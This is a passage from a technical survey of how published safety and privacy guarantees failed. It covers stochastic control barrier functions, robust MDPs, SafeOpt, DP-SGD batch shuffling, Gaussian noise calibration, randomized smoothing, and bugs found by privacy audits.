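Nadjahi and colleagues had proved a similar bound for policies that meet such a requirement, but their algorithms met it only if stopped after one round of improvement. Scholl and colleagues also had to change how the proof estimates the value of an action, because they did not see how to apply Hoeffding's inequality, which the original argument used, to the original estimate. The inequality concerns averages of independent quantities. The new theorem uses averages of observed returns, which must be independent.

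A test of the algorithm on a small benchmark called Wet Chicken showed how little the bound can guarantee. In the benchmark, a boat moves among 25 positions on a river. It earns more the closer it floats to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over the edge. The old policy scores 29.5, random paddling 20.7 and the best possible policy 43.1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $G_{\max} = 40$ and a budget of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 8 below the old policy's score, so it guarantees a score of 21.5, barely better than random paddling.

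Even this weak guarantee makes the algorithm very cautious. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, almost exactly the old policy's score. A million steps raised this to 32.1, or to 35.4 with a sharper error estimate that accounts for the variance of the returns. Halving the budget raises the guaranteed score to 25.5 but lowers the million-step results to 30.9 and 33.2. The version of SPIBB with a hard cutoff is provably safe without Assumption 1, but for the same maximum loss of 8 it would need roughly two million examples of an action in a state before it could change anything there. The repaired guarantee held in every run, which suggests that the bound is much looser than necessary.

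### Barrier functions and random disturbances

Control barrier functions offer a simpler kind of safety rule, which applies at each moment and needs no planning ahead. An engineer picks a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a drone near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall. Without random disturbances, it is enough to require

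$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h.$$

Under this rule, a drone 2 meters from the wall may approach it at up to 2 meters per second, and a drone 10 centimeters away at up to 10 centimeters per second. The distance can shrink no faster than $e^{-t}$, with $t$ in seconds, so it never reaches zero. A program can enforce the rule on any controller, including a learned policy, by replacing each command that breaks it with the closest one that satisfies it. Krasowski and colleagues call this general approach action projection.

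Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended the method to systems with random disturbances, and the journal *Automatica* published the work in 2021. The state $x$ now follows

$$dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW,$$

where $u$ is the control input and $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path with no preferred direction. Clark's condition for a "zero" barrier function is that, whenever $h(x) > 0$, the controller picks an input with

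$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \frac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\sigma^{\top}\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2}\,\sigma\Big) \ge -h(x).$$

The left side is the average rate at which $h$ changes. According to Clark's Theorem 3, a system that starts in the safe set and satisfies this condition stays in the set forever with probability 1. Most earlier results for such systems only bounded the probability of failure over a finite time.

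*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem, which Clark had published, with a one-line example. The example is Brownian motion on a line, with no control or drift, and $h(x) = x$, so the safe set is everything from zero upward. The average rate of change of $h$ is 0, which is at least $-h$ whenever $h$ is positive. The condition therefore holds, and the theorem implies that the path never becomes negative. But a Brownian path that starts at 0 is negative with probability one half at any later time. A path that starts at 1 has about a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100. The condition restricts only the average motion, so noise can still carry the system out of the safe set.

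Clark's proof compares $h$ with a simpler random process that supposedly always stays below $h$ and is unlikely to fall far. To show that the process stays below $h$, the proof picks a small level $\theta$ and follows $h$ from one crossing of that level to the next. It shows that the bound holds between successive crossings, and concludes by induction that it holds for all time.

This conclusion follows only if the crossing times go to infinity. When a Brownian path first reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. For their example, So and colleagues prove that all the crossing times coincide with probability 1. The induction then covers infinitely many intervals of length zero and no time after that moment.

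### What remains of the barrier guarantee

Clark's paper also covers "reciprocal" barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set, as $1/h$ does. It used the same induction to prove them safe. Because So and colleagues could neither complete that argument nor find a counterexample, they wrote a different proof. Their proof uses local time, a measure of how much time a path spends near a given level, instead of counting crossings. The condition on a reciprocal barrier $B$ limits its average growth. From this they derive that, with probability 1, $B$ stays finite over any finite period, so the system does not reach the edge.

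Setting $B = 1/h$ turns this result into a corrected condition for $h$ itself. If $\tilde\mu$ is the average rate of change of $h$ and $\tilde\sigma$ is the strength of the noise in $h$, the controller must ensure

$$\tilde\mu \ge \frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{h} - h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term on the right is what Clark's condition for zero barriers lacked. With noise of strength 1, the controller has to push away from the edge at a rate of about 100 when $h$ is 0.01, and about 1,000 when $h$ is 0.001. Any real motor has a maximum force, so it cannot satisfy this condition all the way to the edge if the noise there stays the same.

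Even a force that grows without limit near the edge may not be enough. If the noise is constant and the force grows only as $1/\sqrt{h}$, So and colleagues show that the system still reaches the edge with positive probability. The force has to grow at least as fast as $1/h$.

The original theorem was attractive because it seemed to provide certainty without such extreme inputs. So and colleagues list five papers that used its guarantee. One, by Pereira, Wang and colleagues (2021), combined barrier functions with deep learning to compute safe controls. The others applied the guarantee to networks of agents, groups under competing constraints, robots with uncertain estimates of their position, and safe sets with corners. The paper on corners, *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023), also modeled a proof on Clark's, dividing the safe set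 into smooth pieces and repeating the induction over crossing times within each piece.

Some papers had not relied on the false theorem. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used the same zero barriers but, as So and colleagues note, claimed only finite-time safety for them. It also pointed out that reciprocal barriers require unbounded inputs at the edge of the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gave separate conditions for safety with probability 1 and proposed another barrier function for calculating the probability of staying safe.

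*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) cites the correction and bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time, rather than aiming for safety with probability 1. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still aims for probability 1, but uses a later, refined condition for zero barriers.

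A barrier function can also fail to keep a system safe when there is no noise. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) gives an example in which the safe set is a disk of radius 1. Inside the disk, the horizontal position never changes and the controller must move the system up or down at speed 1. The function $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ satisfies the usual barrier condition everywhere, but at the rightmost point of the disk the system can stay safe only by standing still, which the controller cannot make it do. The example shows that a barrier function is not in general enough to guarantee safety, so a theorem needs further conditions, for instance on which inputs are available. It does not refute a particular published theorem.

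### Policies for the worst-case environment

Designers often don't know exactly how a system's environment will behave. In a robust Markov decision process (MDP), they specify a set of possible transition rules and look for the policy with the lowest cost under the worst of them. A robust constrained MDP adds safety limits that the policy must meet under every rule. A self-driving car, for example, should keep its distance from obstacles whatever the state of the road. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) presented what they described as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for this problem. They later added an erratum to the first page saying that the main result is incorrect.

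Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm changes the policy in small steps that reduce the worst-case cost or the worst violation of a safety limit. Such a method can get stuck at a policy that no small step improves. This is harmless if every such policy is also the best overall, which follows from a property called subgradient dominance. Every such policy is the best overall when there is a single transition rule and the system has some chance of starting in each state. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this is also true for general sets of transition rules, as another team had before them.

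*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refuted both claims with an example that has three states, two actions and only two possible transition rules. Always taking the first action gives a worst-case cost of 0.1. Always taking the second gives 0.505, yet any small change to that policy raises its worst-case cost. If the algorithm starts there with a small enough step size, it stays nearby. A few months earlier, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had proved with a different construction that robust MDPs can have suboptimal local minima.

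The faulty proof relied on the equation

$$\min_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \langle x, y\rangle = \min_{y \in \operatorname{conv}(Y)} \max_{x \in X} \langle x, y\rangle,$$

where $\operatorname{conv}(Y)$ contains all weighted averages of the elements of $Y$. The erratum gives a counterexample with plain numbers. If $Y$ contains only $-1$ and $1$, and $X$ is the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the left side is 1. The right side is 0, because the average of $-1$ and $1$ is 0. The same thing can happen to the gradients in a robust MDP. Under each of two worst-case rules there may be a clear way to improve the policy, but if the two improvements conflict, their gradients can average to zero and the algorithm stops.

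The 2024 method was meant to avoid a very similar problem. The paper proved that the standard approach, which adds the cost and the safety violations together, can get stuck when their gradients cancel. The new method used only one of these gradients at a time, but it could still get stuck when transition rules conflicted.

A better proof cannot establish the general claim unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues show that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even when the set of rules is finite and the gradients are easy to compute. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total cost is at most 10, and getting within 3.6 of the best possible total is NP-hard. The 2026 paper does restore the guarantee for some problems without separate safety limits, such as those where the worst transition probabilities can vary independently for each state and action.

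That condition does not help with the safety problem the 2024 algorithm was meant to solve. With several safety limits, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard under the same condition.

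## Correct theorems used outside their conditions

Soft-SPIBB's theorem is correct, but simple problems violate one of its assumptions, so the algorithm no longer has a safety proof. At least four other guarantees have failed in the same way. They cover robot tuning, private training of models, private prompts for language models, and certified image classification.

### SafeOpt's error bars

An engineer can tune a drone's controller by trying different settings on the real drone, but a bad setting can destroy the drone. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the setting $x$ with the best performance $f(x)$. Its guarantee is that, with high probability, it never tries a setting whose performance is below a safety threshold $h$. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers and to automate deep brain stimulation.

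SafeOpt uses the trials so far to compute an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ of the performance at every setting and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, which is small near settings it has tried. This method, Gaussian process regression, requires the user to choose a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the performance at two settings should be. SafeOpt then puts error bars of $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ around the estimate. It treats a new setting as safe if a known safe setting nearby has a lower error bar well above $h$, and it uses a Lipschitz constant for $f$ to determine how near the two settings must be. The search is therefore safe if the true performance stays inside the error bars at every setting after every trial.

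Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of $\beta_t$ that ensures this with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\big(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\big)\Big)}.$$

Here $R$ limits the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance the regression assumes, and the matrix $K_t$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of settings tried so far. $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$. The norm is large if $f$ varies more strongly or quickly than the kernel suggests. The user has to know $B$ before the first trial.

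Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant $\beta_t$ of 2 and sometimes 3 or 4. Older versions of the formula contained a quantity that is hard to compute, and they gave error bars so wide that they could stop SafeOpt from exploring at all. SafeOpt needs error bars that hold for every setting throughout the search. A value of 2 may look reasonable because a normally distributed quantity lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but that applies only to one setting at one moment. If the norm of $f$ is 10, the formula never gives a $\beta_t$ below 10.

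Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and computed error bars with $\beta_t = 2$. On average, the true function left the error bars somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. They also ran several versions of the search itself 10,000 times on each function:

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
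|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with $\beta_t = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula with $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula with $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula with $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The last column shows how far the chosen setting's performance is above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance. With $\beta_t = 2$, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in about 4% of runs on average, but in about 29% of runs (2,862 of 10,000) on the worst function. With the correct formula and $B = 2.5$, the average fell below the tolerated 1%. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the rate on the worst function was 13%.

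These functions were artificial, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that people who use constant values have reported good results on real machines. But choosing a constant by trial and error could cause an accident, and SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one accident is too many.

### Two repairs and a rival approach

The first repair, Real-$\beta$-SafeOpt, uses the formula with a valid $B$. It had no violations in the experiments, but it explored less, and when $B$ was twice as large as necessary, more than two thirds of its runs never started. The user still has to find a valid $B$. Fiedler and colleagues review many mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from ordinary knowledge about a machine.

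Their second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), does not use the error bars for safety. After a trial at $x_t$ with measured performance $y_t$, it adds every setting $x$ to the safe set that satisfies

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h,$$

where $E$ limits the measurement noise, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$ and $d$ is the distance between settings. Suppose the measured performance is 5, the noise is at most 0.5, $L$ is 2 and the threshold is 3. The true performance at $x_t$ is then at least 4.5 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.75 is safe. This holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The error bars only influence which safe setting the program tries next, so the user can choose $\beta_t$ freely. LoSBO also found the best settings in the experiments, although it has no proof that it explores enough, which the original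 SafeOpt has under its own conditions.

LoSBO replaces the condition on the norm with conditions on $L$ and $E$. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. They suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that engineers usually know neither value and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. For some machines, both the Lipschitz constant and the norm will be very large, because a tiny change in a setting can make a stable system unstable.

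Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. After each trial, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms and uses one of the largest as $B$. Their proof gives 99% confidence that, with their settings, the whole search is safe with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%. In a test on 200 functions, the program underestimated the norm twice. They also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

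Their proof also requires the norm of the real function to behave like one more random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, since a machine has one fixed performance function and nobody knows what distribution it came from. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernel functions, much like the ones the program generates, so the test is only weak evidence about real machines. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which describes the method's forerunner, assumes instead that the generated functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the real function's norm, which a user cannot check either.

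### DP-SGD with shuffled batches

Each batch in DP-SGD contains only a small random part of the data. An observer who does not know which batches include a given record learns less from the noisy gradients, so the same noise gives a smaller epsilon. The standard calculation of this benefit requires Poisson sampling, in which the program forms every batch by including each record independently with probability $b/n$, where $b$ is the average batch size and $n$ is the number of records.

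Most training programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and use each batch once before shuffling again. This avoids slow random access to large datasets, and common hardware and software work best with batches of a fixed size. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in 2016, wrote that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis". In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found that most open-source implementations still shuffled and that researchers commonly reported the epsilon for Poisson sampling anyway.

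Shuffling reveals more because it puts each record into exactly one batch per pass through the data. Suppose an observer knows every record except one patient's and works out which of the known records are in each batch. With Poisson sampling, this reveals nothing about which batches contain the patient's record, because each record is selected independently of the others. With shuffling, one batch is one known record short, so the patient's record must be in that batch.

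Chua and colleagues use this effect to prove a lower bound on epsilon. In their example, the patient's record contributes $+1$ to the sum of its batch and every other record contributes $-1$. In the neighboring dataset, a dummy record that contributes 0 replaces the patient's record. Before noise is added, a batch of size $b$ sums to $-b+2$ if it contains the patient's record, to $-b+1$ if it contains the dummy and to $-b$ otherwise.

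With 10,000 batches and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability that at least one noisy sum exceeds $-b$ by 2.2 or more is about 0.31 with the patient and 0.0015 with the dummy. If epsilon is 4, the first probability can exceed $e^4 \approx 55$ times the second, or about 0.08, by at most delta, so delta must be at least 0.22. The calculation for Poisson sampling gives a delta below 0.000012 for the same epsilon and noise.

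With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a delta of $10^{-6}$, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.994 with shuffling. With a fixed order known to everyone, epsilon would be about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection in this case. Chua and colleagues also prove that shuffling is sometimes better than Poisson sampling, because it needs a smaller delta when epsilon is large enough. All these results are for a single pass through the data, but a follow-up paper, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), found substantial gaps for several passes as well.

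### Claimed and measured epsilon

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published models are affected, using all 101 combinations of noise level, batches per pass and number of passes from two earlier papers. De and colleagues, who trained image classifiers, disclosed that they shuffled but reported the epsilon for Poisson sampling. Li and colleagues, who trained language models, did not mention shuffling, but their code used a standard data loader that shuffles. For about two thirds of the combinations, the measured epsilon was well above the claimed one. The table gives the largest gaps for six datasets.

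| Dataset | Noise level $\sigma$ | Passes | Claimed epsilon | Measured epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

If we ignore delta, an epsilon of 3 means that one person's record can make an output at most about 20 times as likely. With an epsilon of 12.73, the limit is about 340,000 times. The gaps are largest for the language models, probably because Li and colleagues added little noise so that the models would stay accurate.

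These measurements come from a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker controls the gradients of all records, not from the released models. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs with weaker attackers. They trained a small network on images of clothing with a claimed epsilon of 1 and let the attacker insert one gradient into each batch. The measured epsilon was 3.46 with batches of 100 images and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could insert only the target's own gradient, the measured epsilon never exceeded the claimed value.

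Differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker, so the affected claims are false. But the experiments do not show that anyone could extract personal data from the published models.

Some programs shuffle improperly, either only within a small buffer or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. In the audits, with a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the measured epsilon was 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 with a buffer of a tenth of the dataset, and 1.00 when batches were formed first. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for ordinary, non-private training and found about 10,800 files that shuffle first and 290 that form batches first. A team that adds DP-SGD to code that forms batches first would inherit the mistake.

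The most direct repair is to use Poisson sampling. Opacus, a library for private training, offers it as an option, and *Scalable DP-SGD* shows how to do it for large datasets by splitting the work over many machines. Alternatively, a team can keep shuffling and report a valid epsilon for it. For a single pass, the epsilon for a fixed order is always valid, because Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. However, that epsilon can be much too high when there is a lot of noise. There was still no tight formula for shuffling in 2024, although the audits matched the lower bounds so closely that those bounds may be near the true values.

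### The Gaussian noise formula at large epsilon

Many private programs add Gaussian noise to a result with sensitivity $\Delta$. The classical formula for the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Dwork and Roth's textbook proves that this much noise is enough when epsilon is below 1. The formula can be computed for any epsilon, but it gives too little noise when epsilon is large.

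The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability densities on two neighboring datasets. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $\Delta/\sigma$. The formula makes $\sigma$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so the mean loss grows with the square of $\varepsilon$. For a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so a loss of 1 is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. For an $\varepsilon$ of 16, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 3.3, so a loss of 16 is only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and larger losses are far too common for a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$.

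Balle and Wang (2018) showed how to calculate the right amount of noise for any epsilon. The smallest valid delta is

$$\delta = \Phi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\Big) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If a program uses the classical formula with an epsilon of 16 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the real delta is about 0.00034, which is 34 times too large. For a delta of $10^{-5}$, the real epsilon is about 18.9. At this delta, the classical formula still happens to give enough noise for an epsilon of 8, where its proof no longer applies, but not for an epsilon of 9.

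The formula caused a measurable violation in private in-context learning. In-context learning means putting a few solved examples into a language model's prompt instead of training the model on them. The examples may be confidential, and the model's answers can reveal them. Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed splitting the examples into groups and asking the model the same question with each group. Each response counts as a vote for an answer. Gaussian noise is added to the vote counts, and only the answer with the highest noisy count is published. Replacing one example can move a vote from one answer to another, which gives a sensitivity of $\sqrt{2}$. Wu and colleagues set the amount of noise with the classical formula.

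*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) audited this method on two text classification datasets. The attacker asks the model whether a certain example is in its prompt. A reliable audit needs a very large number of attempts, so Xia and colleagues collected 20,000 noiseless vote counts from the language model and then simulated the noise a million times. With a claimed epsilon of 16, they measured 17.30 and 17.34 on the two datasets. With a claimed epsilon of 8, they measured 7.90 and 7.89, which is no violation, as the exact formula predicts. A conventional audit, which repeats the whole procedure for every attempt, gave 16.49 and 16.01 for the claimed 16, too close to the limit to settle the question.

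The fix is to have the program search for the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies Balle and Wang's formula. For an epsilon of 16, this requires about 14% more noise. With that noise, Xia and colleagues measured an epsilon of about 15.1 for an attacker who learns only the winning answer and 15.8 for one who also learns the noisy vote counts. At small epsilon, the correct calculation improves accuracy because the classical formula adds more noise than necessary. At a claimed epsilon of 1, the measured value was 0.74 with the classical noise and 0.94 with the new noise.

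The audit found a similar problem in another method by Wu and colleagues, which generates text. It represents the answer from each of $T$ groups as a vector of length 1 and adds noise to the average of these vectors. Wu and colleagues took the sensitivity to be 1, but replacing one example can reverse one of the vectors and change the average by up to $2/T$, which is the true sensitivity. A value of 1 is therefore larger than necessary with three or more groups, correct with two, and half the true value with one. With one group, Xia and colleagues measured an epsilon of 25.2 for summaries of chat conversations, against a claimed 16. Using $2/T$ in the noise formula fixes this.

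### Randomized smoothing with noise chosen for each input

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius for an input $x$ is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The proof compares the noisy copies of $x$ with the noisy copies of a nearby input $x'$. It requires the same noise level for both.

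With a single noise level for all inputs, more noise allows larger certified radii but makes the classifier less accurate, and the share of images with a certificate drops abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius. Smoothing can also work worse for some classes than for others. Several teams therefore set the noise level separately for each input, but still calculated the radius with the formula for fixed noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, object that these methods have no formal guarantee, so their certificates are unjustified.

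An artificial example shows how such a certificate can be false. Each small color image in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with a level of 0.5 moves an image by a distance of about 27.7, with little variation between noisy copies. Suppose the underlying classifier labels every image within a distance of 28.4 of $x$ "cat" and all others "dog". About 97% of the noisy copies of $x$ are then labeled "cat", so the formula gives a certified radius of about 0.97. Now suppose the program sets the noise level to 0.525 for an image $x'$ that lies within this radius, at a distance of 0.5 from $x$. The noise moves $x'$ by about 29.1, so only 3% of its noisy copies are labeled "cat", and the smoothed classifier labels $x'$ "dog". The certificate for $x$ is therefore false, although the two noise levels differ by only 5%.

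The effect gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because the length of a noise vector varies less relative to its average. Even slightly different noise levels then produce noisy copies that hardly overlap. Súkeník and colleagues show that the noise level may therefore generally change by only a small percentage per unit of distance. They developed a version of input-dependent smoothing that respects this limit and has valid certificates. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it reduced some of the problems of fixed noise, but they consider further improvement necessary.

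A program could also keep its freely chosen noise levels by storing the answer and radius each time it certifies an input, then giving the same answer to every later input within that radius. If a new certificate would overlap with an old one for a different class, the program shrinks the new radius. The certificates are then true by construction, but the answer to an input can depend on which inputs came before it.

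## Programming errors in differentially private software

A privacy guarantee can also fail because the program does not implement the algorithm described in the theorem, even if the theorem is correct and its conditions hold. Such a program usually runs without raising an error, and its results may look unusually good because many of these mistakes result in too little noise. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) point out in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that a team comparing several private methods at the same epsilon and picking the most accurate is therefore likely to pick one with a bug.

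### Backpropagation Clipping

In 2022, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. They used it to train a network to recognize the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset with 98.9% accuracy, at a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of $10^{-5}$. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this beat the best earlier methods by a factor of 30.

Backpropagation Clipping clips the two quantities that are multiplied to produce each layer's gradient, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's finished gradient. For each example, the program limits the layer's input to a length of $C_1$ and the error signal that travels back to the layer from the end of the network to a length of $C_2$. The layer's gradient for one example therefore has a length of at most $C_1 C_2$, and the program adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that limit. The most accurate setting used $C_1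 = 1$, $C_2 = 0.01$ and batches of 4,096 images.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the claim by treating the training program as a black box. They took an image from MNIST's test set, gave it a wrong label, drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner and added it to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. For each model they computed the loss on that image, which measures how badly the model predicts the image's label. If the loss was below 2.64, they guessed that the model had trained on the image. They guessed this for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

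At an epsilon of 0.21, the bound on an attacker's true and false positive rates, TPR $\le e^{\varepsilon}$ FPR $+\, \delta$, would allow only about 216 true positives for 174 false ones. Solving it for epsilon gives the audit formula

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

With the observed rates, the right side is about 3.34. But rates from a finite sample can be off by luck. In an extreme case, an attack that makes one correct guess and no false ones would "prove" an infinite epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used confidence bounds. The true positive rate is almost certainly above 4,491 per 100,000 and the false positive rate almost certainly below 274 per 100,000, which gives

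$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274} \approx 2.796.$$

The chance that the two bounds are wrong is below one in ten billion. The real epsilon is therefore more than 13 times the claimed one, and a better attack could raise this lower bound.

A result like this is valid only if the attack was fixed in advance. Tramèr and colleagues had tried 25 images and many thresholds to find a good combination, so they discarded the models from that search and trained new ones for the final count. The whole project used eight graphics processors for 50 hours. A much smaller audit of 1,000 models, which takes one processor about eight hours, would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 with 99% confidence.

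### Dividing by the batch size twice

Like most training programs, this one averaged the loss over the batch, so each example's error signal was already divided by the batch size, 4,096, when the program clipped it. The programmers mistakenly divided the sensitivity by 4,096 as well, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, describe the same mistake in a flawed refinement of DP-SGD. Leaving out the noise, the correct and the faulty calculation are

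$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \text{clip}_C(g_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in B} \text{clip}_C\!\Big(\frac{g_i}{|B|}\Big),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $|B|$ is the batch size. One added example can change the first result by at most $C/|B|$, but it can change the second by $C$. Suppose $C$ is 0.01, the batch size is 4,096 and an example has a gradient of length 1. The correct program clips this to 0.01 and then divides, so the example contributes 0.0000024. The faulty program divides first and gets 0.00024, which is already below the limit, so it clips nothing. The example then contributes 100 times as much as the noise allows for.

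Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple check that would have exposed the error. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most $s$, the gradient of a batch of $|B|$ examples can have a norm of at most $|B| \cdot s$. The gradients in the Backpropagation Clipping code exceeded this limit. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and set out to raise the noise to the level their theory requires, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

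Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other private training code. The programmers fixed one, from 2018, before their paper went through peer review. The other was reported in 2020 in a bug report for the library TensorFlow Privacy, which was still under discussion when Tramèr and colleagues wrote. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, add that the noise level is easy to get wrong when several machines share the work, because a programmer may add noise to each machine's average instead of to the total. They also mention that the official example of private training for JAX, a library for numerical computing, reused a random seed, so different sets of model parameters did not get independent noise. Repeated noise can cancel out when someone compares the parameters.

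### A test that needs two runs

An audit like the one of Backpropagation Clipping can show that a program leaks too much, but not which line is responsible. The number of runs it needs also grows quickly with the number of private steps, which makes it impractical for long programs. Cebere and colleagues developed a test called Re:cord-play that needs only two runs and identifies the faulty step. In 2026 they reported testing 12 open-source privacy libraries and finding 13 privacy violations.

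The test relies on how people normally write differentially private programs: a few steps add noise, and ordinary code prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. It checks that private data influences the published result only through the inputs of the noise steps, and only as much as the declared sensitivity allows.

1. Run the program on a small dataset. At each noise step, record the kind of noise, the settings, the exact input, the output and the state of the random number generator.
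2. Run the program again on a neighboring dataset. At each noise step, check that the kind of noise and the settings match the record, and save the new input. Then skip the step and return the recorded output.
3. Compare the two inputs of each noise step. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the sensitivity is wrong.

The second run must reuse the recorded output because new noise would change the results and everything the program computes from them, even in a correct program. With the outputs held fixed, any other difference between the runs must come from the private data.

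Cebere and colleagues give the example of a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds Laplace noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. Adding a fourth record to a dataset of three changes the value before noise from 6 to 8. This is a difference of 2, so the declared sensitivity is too small.

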